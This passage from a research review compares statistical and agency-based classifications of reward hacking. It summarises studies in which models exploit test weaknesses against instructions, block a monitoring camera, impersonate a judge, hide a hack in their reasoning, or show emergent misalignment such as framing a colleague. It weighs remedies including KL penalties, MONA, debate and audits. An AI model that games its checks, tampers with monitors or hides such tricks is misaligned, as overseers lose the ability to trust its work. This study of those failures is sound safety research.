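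For a single test, error-incoherence is the pass rate. A model that deliberately sabotages one run in ten and passes the rest scores 0.9, the same as a model that fails one run in ten by chance. An auditor who skips a random section of each report is also inconsistent, but for a good strategic reason. A faulty till that adds a zero every time is the opposite case, since its error is all bias and it has no goals.

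The study has a more basic limit as evidence about reward hacking. Hägele and colleagues split bias into the model's average deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what people intended. They believed the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that where the training objective is badly specified, it will dominate as models become more capable and the other errors shrink. Their results therefore suggest that capable models often fail inconsistently when the objective is sound, while their argument predicts that a flawed objective will produce consistent failures, in which the model does what its training rewarded.

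### Whether learning to hack creates an adversary

A model that learns to game one reward might also become hostile in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in models that had learned to hack the company's own training environments for coding. Because outsiders cannot examine Anthropic's models or training, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

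The researchers used two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. The coding problems had three known weaknesses that let a model pass the tests without solving the problem. In one setting, the prompt described the weaknesses and told the model not to exploit them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as fake news articles and blog posts, that described the weaknesses. A third setting accidentally combined the documents and the prompt. The researchers then ran six tests of misaligned behavior, and one of these, Frame Colleague, produced by far the highest rates.

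| How the model learned of the weaknesses | Which models learned to hack | Average misalignment rate in the listed runs | Highest rate on Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | All four | 4.0–6.4% | 27% |
| Documents | Both Olmo models | 5.7–12.8% | 65% |
| Both | All four | 2.3–14.8% | 71% |

The models learned to hack far more reliably than they became misaligned. Even the high misalignment averages depend heavily on one test. In the run that averaged 12.8 percent, the model scored 65 percent on Frame Colleague but averaged 2.4 percent on the other five tests. In the combined setting, the largest model learned to hack, but its misalignment rate fell.

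It is also uncertain how much of the misalignment came from hacking. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reward training, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found in their models. To isolate the effect of hacking, Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same way but with the weaknesses removed. The larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model. The difference was less clear for the smaller one, which had the 65 percent rate, because its comparison model had also become more misaligned.

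The prompt-only setting is most relevant to the word "knowingly". The prompt for every problem told the model not to exploit the weaknesses, so no probe was needed to show that it had this information. All four models learned to exploit them anyway, yet the most misaligned runs averaged only 4 to 6 percent across the six tests. At least in these models, acting against a stated wish in one kind of task poorly predicts hostility elsewhere.

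Sometimes the model wrote only about an honest solution in its reasoning, then exploited a weakness anyway. This was more common under a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, and Golechha and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized the hack in such cases. Someone reading the transcript could easily take this for concealment, but if the suggestion is right, the model had less of a plan than one that openly discussed how to cheat.

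### How consistently people apply the labels

The same person may also classify one case in several ways. Ben Pace labelled the case of a powerful person whom others stop contradicting as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for extremal, the only type left. A reader offered a clearer way to tell the types apart, and gave as an example of regressional failure someone who gets to an empty inbox by automatically deleting all incoming email. By Garrabrant's definitions this is causal, because the filter empties the inbox without dealing with any email.

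Professional evaluations have similar problems. Before using the tests from Anthropic's study, Golechha and colleagues had to correct a grading method that sometimes marked gibberish, confusion or a misread question as misalignment. Anthropic's change of mind about Mythos 5 amounted to moving the same transcript from Shah and colleagues' category of mistakes to misalignment. New evidence prompted that change, whereas Pace had all the relevant facts from the start and was unsure which definition they met.

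Grue_Slinky's proposal to sort existing collections of examples could measure the problem if at least two people sorted the examples independently. Their rate of agreement would need to be corrected for chance, which Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, does. Suppose two raters each label 80 of 100 cases adversarial, and they agree on 70 cases. Raters who assigned the same numbers of labels at random would agree on 68 on average, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

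The study should also include invented cases that state what the model was trying to do. If raters agreed on those but not on real transcripts, they would need better evidence of what real models were trying to do. If they disagreed on both, the definitions would need revising.

### What would count as evidence of agency

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call Garrabrant's four types "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" when applied to language models. They argue that a symptom such as gaming an evaluation cannot identify the type by itself, because each type requires evidence of its own mechanism. For the adversarial type, that mechanism is an agent that uses the proxy for its own ends. A developer could look for it by changing the situation and checking whether the behavior changes as it would if the model were pursuing a goal.

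The coding model that recognizes three lists might have learned a habit, might be pursuing a high score for its own sake, or might be pursuing the score as a means to something else. These possibilities lead to different predictions.

| What the developer changes | Habit | Pursuit of the score | A further goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests use new lists that the model can't see | It still writes code for particular lists | It looks for another exploit or solves the problem | The same, as long as a high score helps |
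| The model learns that nobody will score its answer | It still writes code for particular lists | It has no reason to cheat | It does whatever serves the goal |
| The model learns that a person will read its code | No change | It hides the trick if discovery would lower its score | It hides the trick if discovery would threaten the goal |

These are idealized cases, and a real model could combine them. Mythos 5's response to reminders resembled a habit, while its response to private notes resembled concern for its audience. If a model's behavior doesn't change in the second row, it may not have believed the developer's claim that nobody would score its answer. Showing the same material to fresh copies of the model, as Anthropic did, could help check whether they find the claim credible.

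The developer has to run these tests on a fixed copy of the model. If training continues after the developer changes the tests, the model may soon find a new exploit even if it has no goals, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic in a similar way, without trying to defeat it. A new exploit that appears only after further training is therefore weak evidence that the model is an adversary, though it is good evidence that the developer is facing something that adapts.

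## Which classification better predicts the remedy that works?

When a model games its proxy, a good label should help the developer choose a fix before knowing whether it will work. Researchers have tested several fixes, but none of their experiments directly compares statistical labels with labels based on agency. For each experiment, we can still ask what an engineer who knew only the label would have predicted. The answers are somewhat suspect, because it is easy to read the right prediction into a label once the result is known.

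### Remedies for the statistical types

For regressional failure, *Embedded Agency* recommends a Bayes estimate, which replaces each option's score with the expected value of V given that score. This removes the average disappointment, but it changes which option is chosen only when some scores are noisier than others.

Garrabrant's remedies for extremal failure are quantilization and regularization, both of which keep the optimizer close to familiar options. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, such as one over the actions a careful person might take, and a fraction q. It chooses an action in three steps.

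1. Rank the actions by U.
2. Go down the ranking until the actions so far have a total probability of q under the base distribution.
3. Pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

(If several actions tie at the cutoff, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.)

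A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. Suppose one action in 100,000 earns an enormous U by causing a disaster. An optimizer that maximizes U will choose it, but a quantilizer with q = 1 percent will choose it only one time in 1,000. The designer doesn't have to know which action is dangerous, only that such actions are rare in the base distribution.

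The protection sacrifices a lot of V if the label is wrong. With normal noise of the same size as V, the highest-scoring of a million options has an expected V of about 3.4, while a quantilizer with q = 1 percent gets about 1.9. A designer who mistook this regressional failure for an extremal one would lose almost half of V and gain nothing. Shah and colleagues don't expect limiting the amount of optimization to be worthwhile, because it restricts an AI system's planning everywhere, including where the proxy is fine.

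The usual form of regularization for language models is a KL penalty. Training maximizes the average U minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose the original model gives one answer 99 percent of the time and another answer, which scores 2 points higher, 1 percent of the time. After training, the second answer has a probability of 7 percent if β is 1, 36 percent if β is 0.5, and 97 percent if β is 0.25. But if an error in U makes the second answer score 20 points higher, its probability rises to nearly 100 percent even when β is 1. A quantilizer would limit the increase in its probability to a factor of 1/q, however large the error was.

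The remedy for causal failure is to work out what causes what before intervening. A teacher might notice that students who ask questions learn more, and decide to award marks for each question. If interest in the subject causes both the questions and the learning, the marks will produce many questions and little learning.

### Remedies for opponents

The teacher example comes from *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), which is mainly about measuring people who have a reason to game the measure. Four of its methods make gaming harder or less rewarding.

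- With a secret metric, people can't aim at the details of the measure, though they need to understand the goal or the rewards will seem arbitrary. Secrecy wears off as people see who gets rewarded.
- With post-hoc specification, the designer settles part of the metric, such as the weights, after everyone has acted. Feedback comes late, and whoever sets the weights may be biased or corrupt.
- With randomization, people know the possible metrics but not which of them will count.
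- With diversification, several metrics count at once. This helps only if people can't game them all in the same way. Testing more school subjects does nothing about students who cheat on tests.

Randomization works by reducing the expected payoff from gaming. Suppose a salesperson must put in $400 worth of effort to game a metric that pays a $600 bonus. If the employer picks one of three such metrics at random at the end of the year, gaming one of them brings in $200 on average, which is less than the effort is worth. Gaming all three would take $1,200 worth of effort to earn the same $600 bonus.

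An employer can also change the incentive, for example by paying a fixed bonus for reaching a target instead of rewarding every extra sale. Manheim warns that a limit can itself become a target. After regulators capped the hours airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

Some of these methods would help even without an opponent. A school that measures only reading and arithmetic gives science a weight of zero, and diversification corrects this whether or not anyone is cheating. The designer in Neth's example, who left beauty out of the proxy, needs the same remedy. Manheim also recommends causal analysis and limits on maximization, which are the remedies for two of the statistical types, so the two sets of recommended remedies overlap.

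Secrecy does not carry over well to training AI models. A training algorithm can exploit a rule without having access to it, because the scores show which answers the rule favors. Developers can keep a measure effectively secret only by leaving it out of training and using it to check the result.

### What a KL penalty achieves

The best-known experiment on optimizing a learned reward comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as V and had it judge 100,000 pairs of answers. On those judgments they trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimized the proxies by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, V followed these curves:

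Best-of-n: V = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: V = d(a − b·log d)

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its best-of-n curve on results for n up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues interpreted the curves with the four Goodhart types. V fell, which regressional failure with normal noise can't cause. They attributed the fall, and most of the constant b, to extremal failure, because the optimized answers had drifted away from the answers used to train the proxy. They thought regressional failure was reflected in a, as the amount by which V initially rises more slowly than U. They expected causal failure to look much like regressional failure in these data, so the experiment could not have distinguished the two.

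The interpretation leads to a prediction about one remedy, which is to divide training into k rounds and retrain the reward model on fresh feedback before each one. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, V increases by b·d·log k, while the part of the curve that contains regressional failure doesn't change. An engineer would therefore collect fresh feedback after diagnosing extremal failure but not after diagnosing regressional failure. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it. It can't hold for every k, since it also implies that ten rounds would make the peak of V ten times as high.

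They did test the KL penalty, which is the standard remedy for the type of failure they had diagnosed. The penalty allowed a higher U at a given divergence, but V at that divergence was no better. Its effect on V was like that of stopping training early. An engineer who went by the label would have avoided overshooting but would have gained nothing over someone who stopped at the right moment. (The result may depend on the training settings, as Gao and colleagues point out.)

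V peaked at almost the same divergence for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between U and V was also about the same. If the trained model were behaving like an opponent, the more capable one should have found the proxy's errors sooner. But the comparison covers only two sizes, both far weaker than current models. Gao and colleagues considered these models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, did not test adversarial failure, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate it. The experiment therefore supports the statistical labels only for models that nobody expected to act as adversaries.

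Kwa and colleagues found that whether the KL penalty fails depends on the tail of the error, as in their theorems about selection. Suppose the error has a heavy tail, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t. A policy can raise the average error by more than 1 by shifting a total probability of 1/t onto answers with errors above t. The resulting KL divergence is about 0.08 at t = 100 and less than 0.002 at t = 10,000. With a light tail, where the chance of an error above t is exp(−t), a similar shift produces divergences of about 0.94 and 1.00 at the same values of t. If the tail is heavy, U can therefore rise without limit at almost no penalty while V stays the same.

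This proves that such policies exist, but training might not find them. A reward with an upper limit rules them out. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, the penalty works, and a developer can make V as high as desired by relaxing the penalty.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be safe in this respect, because their scores looked light-tailed. For one model, using the highest-scoring text they found in 1 percent of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But they concluded that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked, because the errors in real reward models probably depend on V.

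The label "extremal" suggests a KL penalty whether the error distribution has a light or heavy tail. An engineer would have needed to know the shape of that distribution to predict whether the penalty would work. This is statistical information, but it is more detailed than any of the four types. Knowing whether the model was an adversary would not have helped.

### Planning for the worst reward

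Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, designed a remedy around an opponent who doesn't exist. They assume that U and V have a known correlation r in the behavior of a reference policy, such as an earlier version of the system. After rescaling, one can write V = rU + √(1 − r²)·W, where W is everything in V that has nothing to do with U. Since nobody knows W, they imagine an adversary who looks at the trained policy and then picks the worst possible W. The policy's guaranteed improvement in V over the reference policy is then at least

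r·E[U] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[U]²),

where χ² is a measure of how far the policy's behavior has moved from that of the reference policy. Subtracting E[U]² removes the part of the move that goes directly into raising U, because the adversary can't turn that part against the designer.

If r is 0.6, a modest policy that raises U by 1 with a χ² of 1.25 has a guaranteed gain of 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. An aggressive policy that raises U by 2 with a χ² of 13 could have a gain as low as 1.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.2. The method therefore selects the modest policy, even though it raises U less.

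A designer who starts from an opponent who might exploit the proxy therefore ends up with a regularizer, the standard remedy for extremal failure. Its formula is close to that of ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes distance from the reference policy without considering every reward that fits the correlation. A designer who instead asked where the proxy had never been tested would write almost the same code.

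Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose monitoring, a small game about watering tomatoes, and the training of a language model. Their method did better under the worst-case reward and was competitive with ORPO under the true one. The first result is partly expected, since they trained their method for the worst case. In a fairer test, they kept the traffic and pandemic policies fixed and drew 1,000 other possible true rewards at each of several correlations. Their method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. ORPO also improved when they trained its distance estimate more thoroughly, so better measurement of unfamiliar behavior helps even without the imagined adversary.

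A designer has to guess r, and the best values found by search ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The guarantee also doesn't cover actions that the reference policy never takes.

### A penalty that moves the problem

Reward models tend to score long answers higher, and the obvious fix is to penalize length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did this while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning. They did four training runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

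| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy on trivia stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models then score the lack of hedging as confidence. They call the general pattern reward bias substitution, in which a fix for one bias moves optimization pressure to another. The rise in confidence is small, however, and the experiment doesn't show that this rise caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also have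 been worse for other reasons.

A penalty on one feature can also move another. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the original model's answers, each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of −0.5 because hedging takes words. U rewards each with 1 point per unit, and β is 1. Training with a KL penalty then shifts the average of each feature by its own weight plus the correlation times the other feature's weight, so both averages rise by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If a length penalty then changes the weight of length from 1 to −1, length falls to 1.5 below its original average. Confidence rises to 1.5 above its original average, three times the earlier increase, even though its weight hasn't changed.

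An engineer who called the original problem causal, because padding raises the score without improving the answer, would have penalized the padding, which was the fix that backfired. An engineer who called it adversarial would have correctly expected the model to find another route, but there was no adversary, since nothing in the calculation above could have a goal.

A developer also can't tell from the adversarial label which route comes next. Someone who had studied how the features correlate could have named confidence as a candidate, and would probably have named sycophancy too. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Yet the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on a test of sycophancy. A developer can use correlations to decide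 what to check, but not to be sure what will happen.

Relocation of this kind blurs the line between the two classifications, because continued training can get around a fix much as the dishonest manager did. The two are still distinguishable because relocation by training ends when training does, while a model with aims of its own could keep looking for ways around the fix after the developer had frozen its weights.

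Lamparth and colleagues also proved that a test on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful fix from relocation or overcorrection, even if the tester knows V for every answer in the set. The outcome depends on the model that the developer then trains. If length and confidence were uncorrelated in the calculation above, the same penalty would not change confidence. Testers can distinguish the outcomes by comparing answers from models trained with and without the fix, provided they measure V and every other feature that might have changed.

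None of the 30 published works on reducing such biases reported enough to show that its fix had succeeded in this sense. One length correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a set of prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, all four leading reward models now preferred shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

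### Taking away the reward for tampering

Camera Dropbox is a small test environment in which an agent on a 4-by-4 board earns a reward for a delivery task while a camera monitors it. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can earn the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues used this environment in 2025 to test a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval).

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with everything that follows from it, so blocking the camera gets credit for the later double score. MONA prevents this by training over only a short stretch of steps and having an overseer who considers the long-term consequences approve or disapprove of each one. If the overseer sees no merit in blocking the camera, the later double score can't make up for the missing approval. Both parts are necessary, because without the approval a short-sighted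 agent would have no reason to take useful steps whose benefits come later.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the original code and checked the published comparison against the data released with it. Ordinary training produced tampering in 91.5 percent of cases and the intended behavior in 7.7 percent, while MONA produced no tampering and the intended behavior in 99.9 percent. These figures come from the original experiment, not a new run.

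In a new experiment, Heath replaced the perfect overseer with classifiers trained on examples. The best version still produced no tampering, but it showed the intended behavior in only 11.9 percent of cases. The training runs were very short, at most about 3,000 steps compared with roughly a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once. An agent that rarely achieves anything has few chances to tamper, so the lack of tampering proves little here.

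Both classifications would have led to MONA. The camera gives the agent a way to raise U that bypasses V, which is causal failure, and Krakovna and Kumar advised dealing with tampering by ensuring that the agent gains nothing from it. Someone who saw the agent as an opponent would have changed its incentives, which is the same remedy. Shah and colleagues are doubtful about limiting the amount of optimization but more favorable to limiting the planning horizon, since this need not hurt performance over shorter periods. In Camera Dropbox, limiting the horizon did not reduce performance as long as the overseer was perfect. Neither classification helps with the difficult part, which was finding a good overseer.

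### Training a critic against the model

Of these remedies, debate comes closest to treating the model as an opponent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style math problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, provided the reward by judging whether each final answer was correct. This judge did not change during training. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic, reading each solution and arguing against it before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

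Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic, and held up as training went on. With training on the correct answers themselves, accuracy reached 77.3 percent.

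The gain at the peak is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the lack of a decline more important, since a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. For debate, they also used a learning rate four times lower and devoted only half of each batch to the solver. Slower training may have delayed some of the hacking, though it wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

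An engineer thinking in statistical types would probably have treated the judge's errors as extremal and kept the solver close to the original model. Thinking about an opponent who moves second leads more naturally to a defense that also learns, and the experiments favor that defense. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside the solver gave no better results than having no critic.

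The critic then became a problem of its own. Without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all prompts because the judge was biased toward long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also cut short some explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Asking what each party gains makes this easy to predict, since the critic was rewarded for winning rather than for being right.

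In a further experiment, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, which conflicted with what training rewarded. Its accuracy started much lower, but training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. In a version with a weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead the judge. This made the judge less reliable, but the solver's peak accuracy was again about the same. In these runs, the reward predicted the solver's accuracy better than its instructions did. However, an instruction in a prompt is a mild form of bad intent, and a goal acquired in training might be harder to override.

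Debate helped more with the weakened judge, and giving the solver a second turn to answer the critic helped further. Two remedies without a critic made things worse. Hacking set in faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side, and accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly when the solver had to write numbered steps.

### Checking a sample of accepted answers

Of these remedies, only MONA with its perfect overseer gives the developer new information about V, and this difference may matter more than the label. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training in which a program accepts or rejects each answer. They assume the program accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks.

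Suppose the program accepts two types of answer, A and B, and one type is correct while the other is a hack. Everything the developer can observe during training is the same whichever type is the hack. An adjustment that makes B rarer reduces hacks if B is the hack, but reduces correct answers if A is. So no method that relies only on the program's verdicts can guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct answers. Moya and colleagues point out that this applies to regularization too. Correctly diagnosing extremal failure would not overcome this limit.

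Audits can reduce reward hacking. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a program that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary training, 99.4 percent of the model's test answers passed the check, but only 2.2 percent were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer and adjusted training to make the hacks they found less likely, 97.2 percent of test answers were correct. When they audited a random quarter of accepted answers, 95.2 percent were correct.

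Someone worried about an opponent would audit at random so that nobody could predict which answers would go unchecked, while a statistician would do so to get a representative sample. Both would have chosen the remedy that worked, so the experiment can't show whose reason was right. The task was also artificial, and the audits never made mistakes, which would be hard to achieve in open-ended work.

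### How the predictions compare

The statistical approach was better at predicting how a remedy would behave. The tail of the error distribution determines whether a KL penalty can fail, and the correlations between features suggest where a penalty will push the model. But both predictions rely on details more specific than the four types. An engineer who knew only that a failure was extremal or causal would have chosen a KL penalty that did no more than early stopping, or a length penalty that did harm.

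Thinking about opponents better predicted that a simple fix would not last and that a critic should train alongside the model. But these predictions depended on whether something adapted, and they came true in systems where nobody had shown that the model had goals. The experiments were also all on models in training, when the reward shapes what they do. They provide little evidence about a deployed model that pursues a goal of its own, where agency-based labels ought to be most useful.

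Researchers could compare the two classifications directly by collecting a set of failures and giving one group of engineers only the statistical label for each failure and another group only the agency label. Both groups would choose remedies in advance. The researchers would then try every remedy on every failure and count how often each group had picked one that worked.

| Remedy | Label that points to it | Observed result |
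|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on a learned reward (Gao and colleagues) | Extremal | Acted like early stopping; V at a given divergence did not improve |
| KL penalty with heavy-tailed error (Kwa and colleagues) | Extremal, though the tail predicts that it can fail | Proof that U can rise without limit at almost no penalty; the reward models tested looked light-tailed |
| Training for the worst plausible reward (Liu and colleagues) | Extremal or adversarial | Better worst-case results than ORPO, with competitive true reward |
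| Length penalty (Lamparth and colleagues) | Causal; the adversarial label predicts relocation | Shorter answers, higher confidence, and trivia accuracy down from 56% to 41% |
| Short horizon with perfect approval (original MONA data, checked by Heath) | Causal or adversarial | Tampering down from 91.5% to 0%; intended behavior in 99.9% of cases |
| Short horizon with learned approval (Heath) | Causal or adversarial | No tampering, but intended behavior in only 11.9% of cases |
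| Debate with a critic that also trains (Kenton and colleagues) | Adversarial | Peak accuracy up from 72.6% to 74.7%, with little later decline; needed word limits |
| Random audits of a quarter of accepted answers (Moya and colleagues) | Either | Correct answers up from 2.2% to 95.2% |
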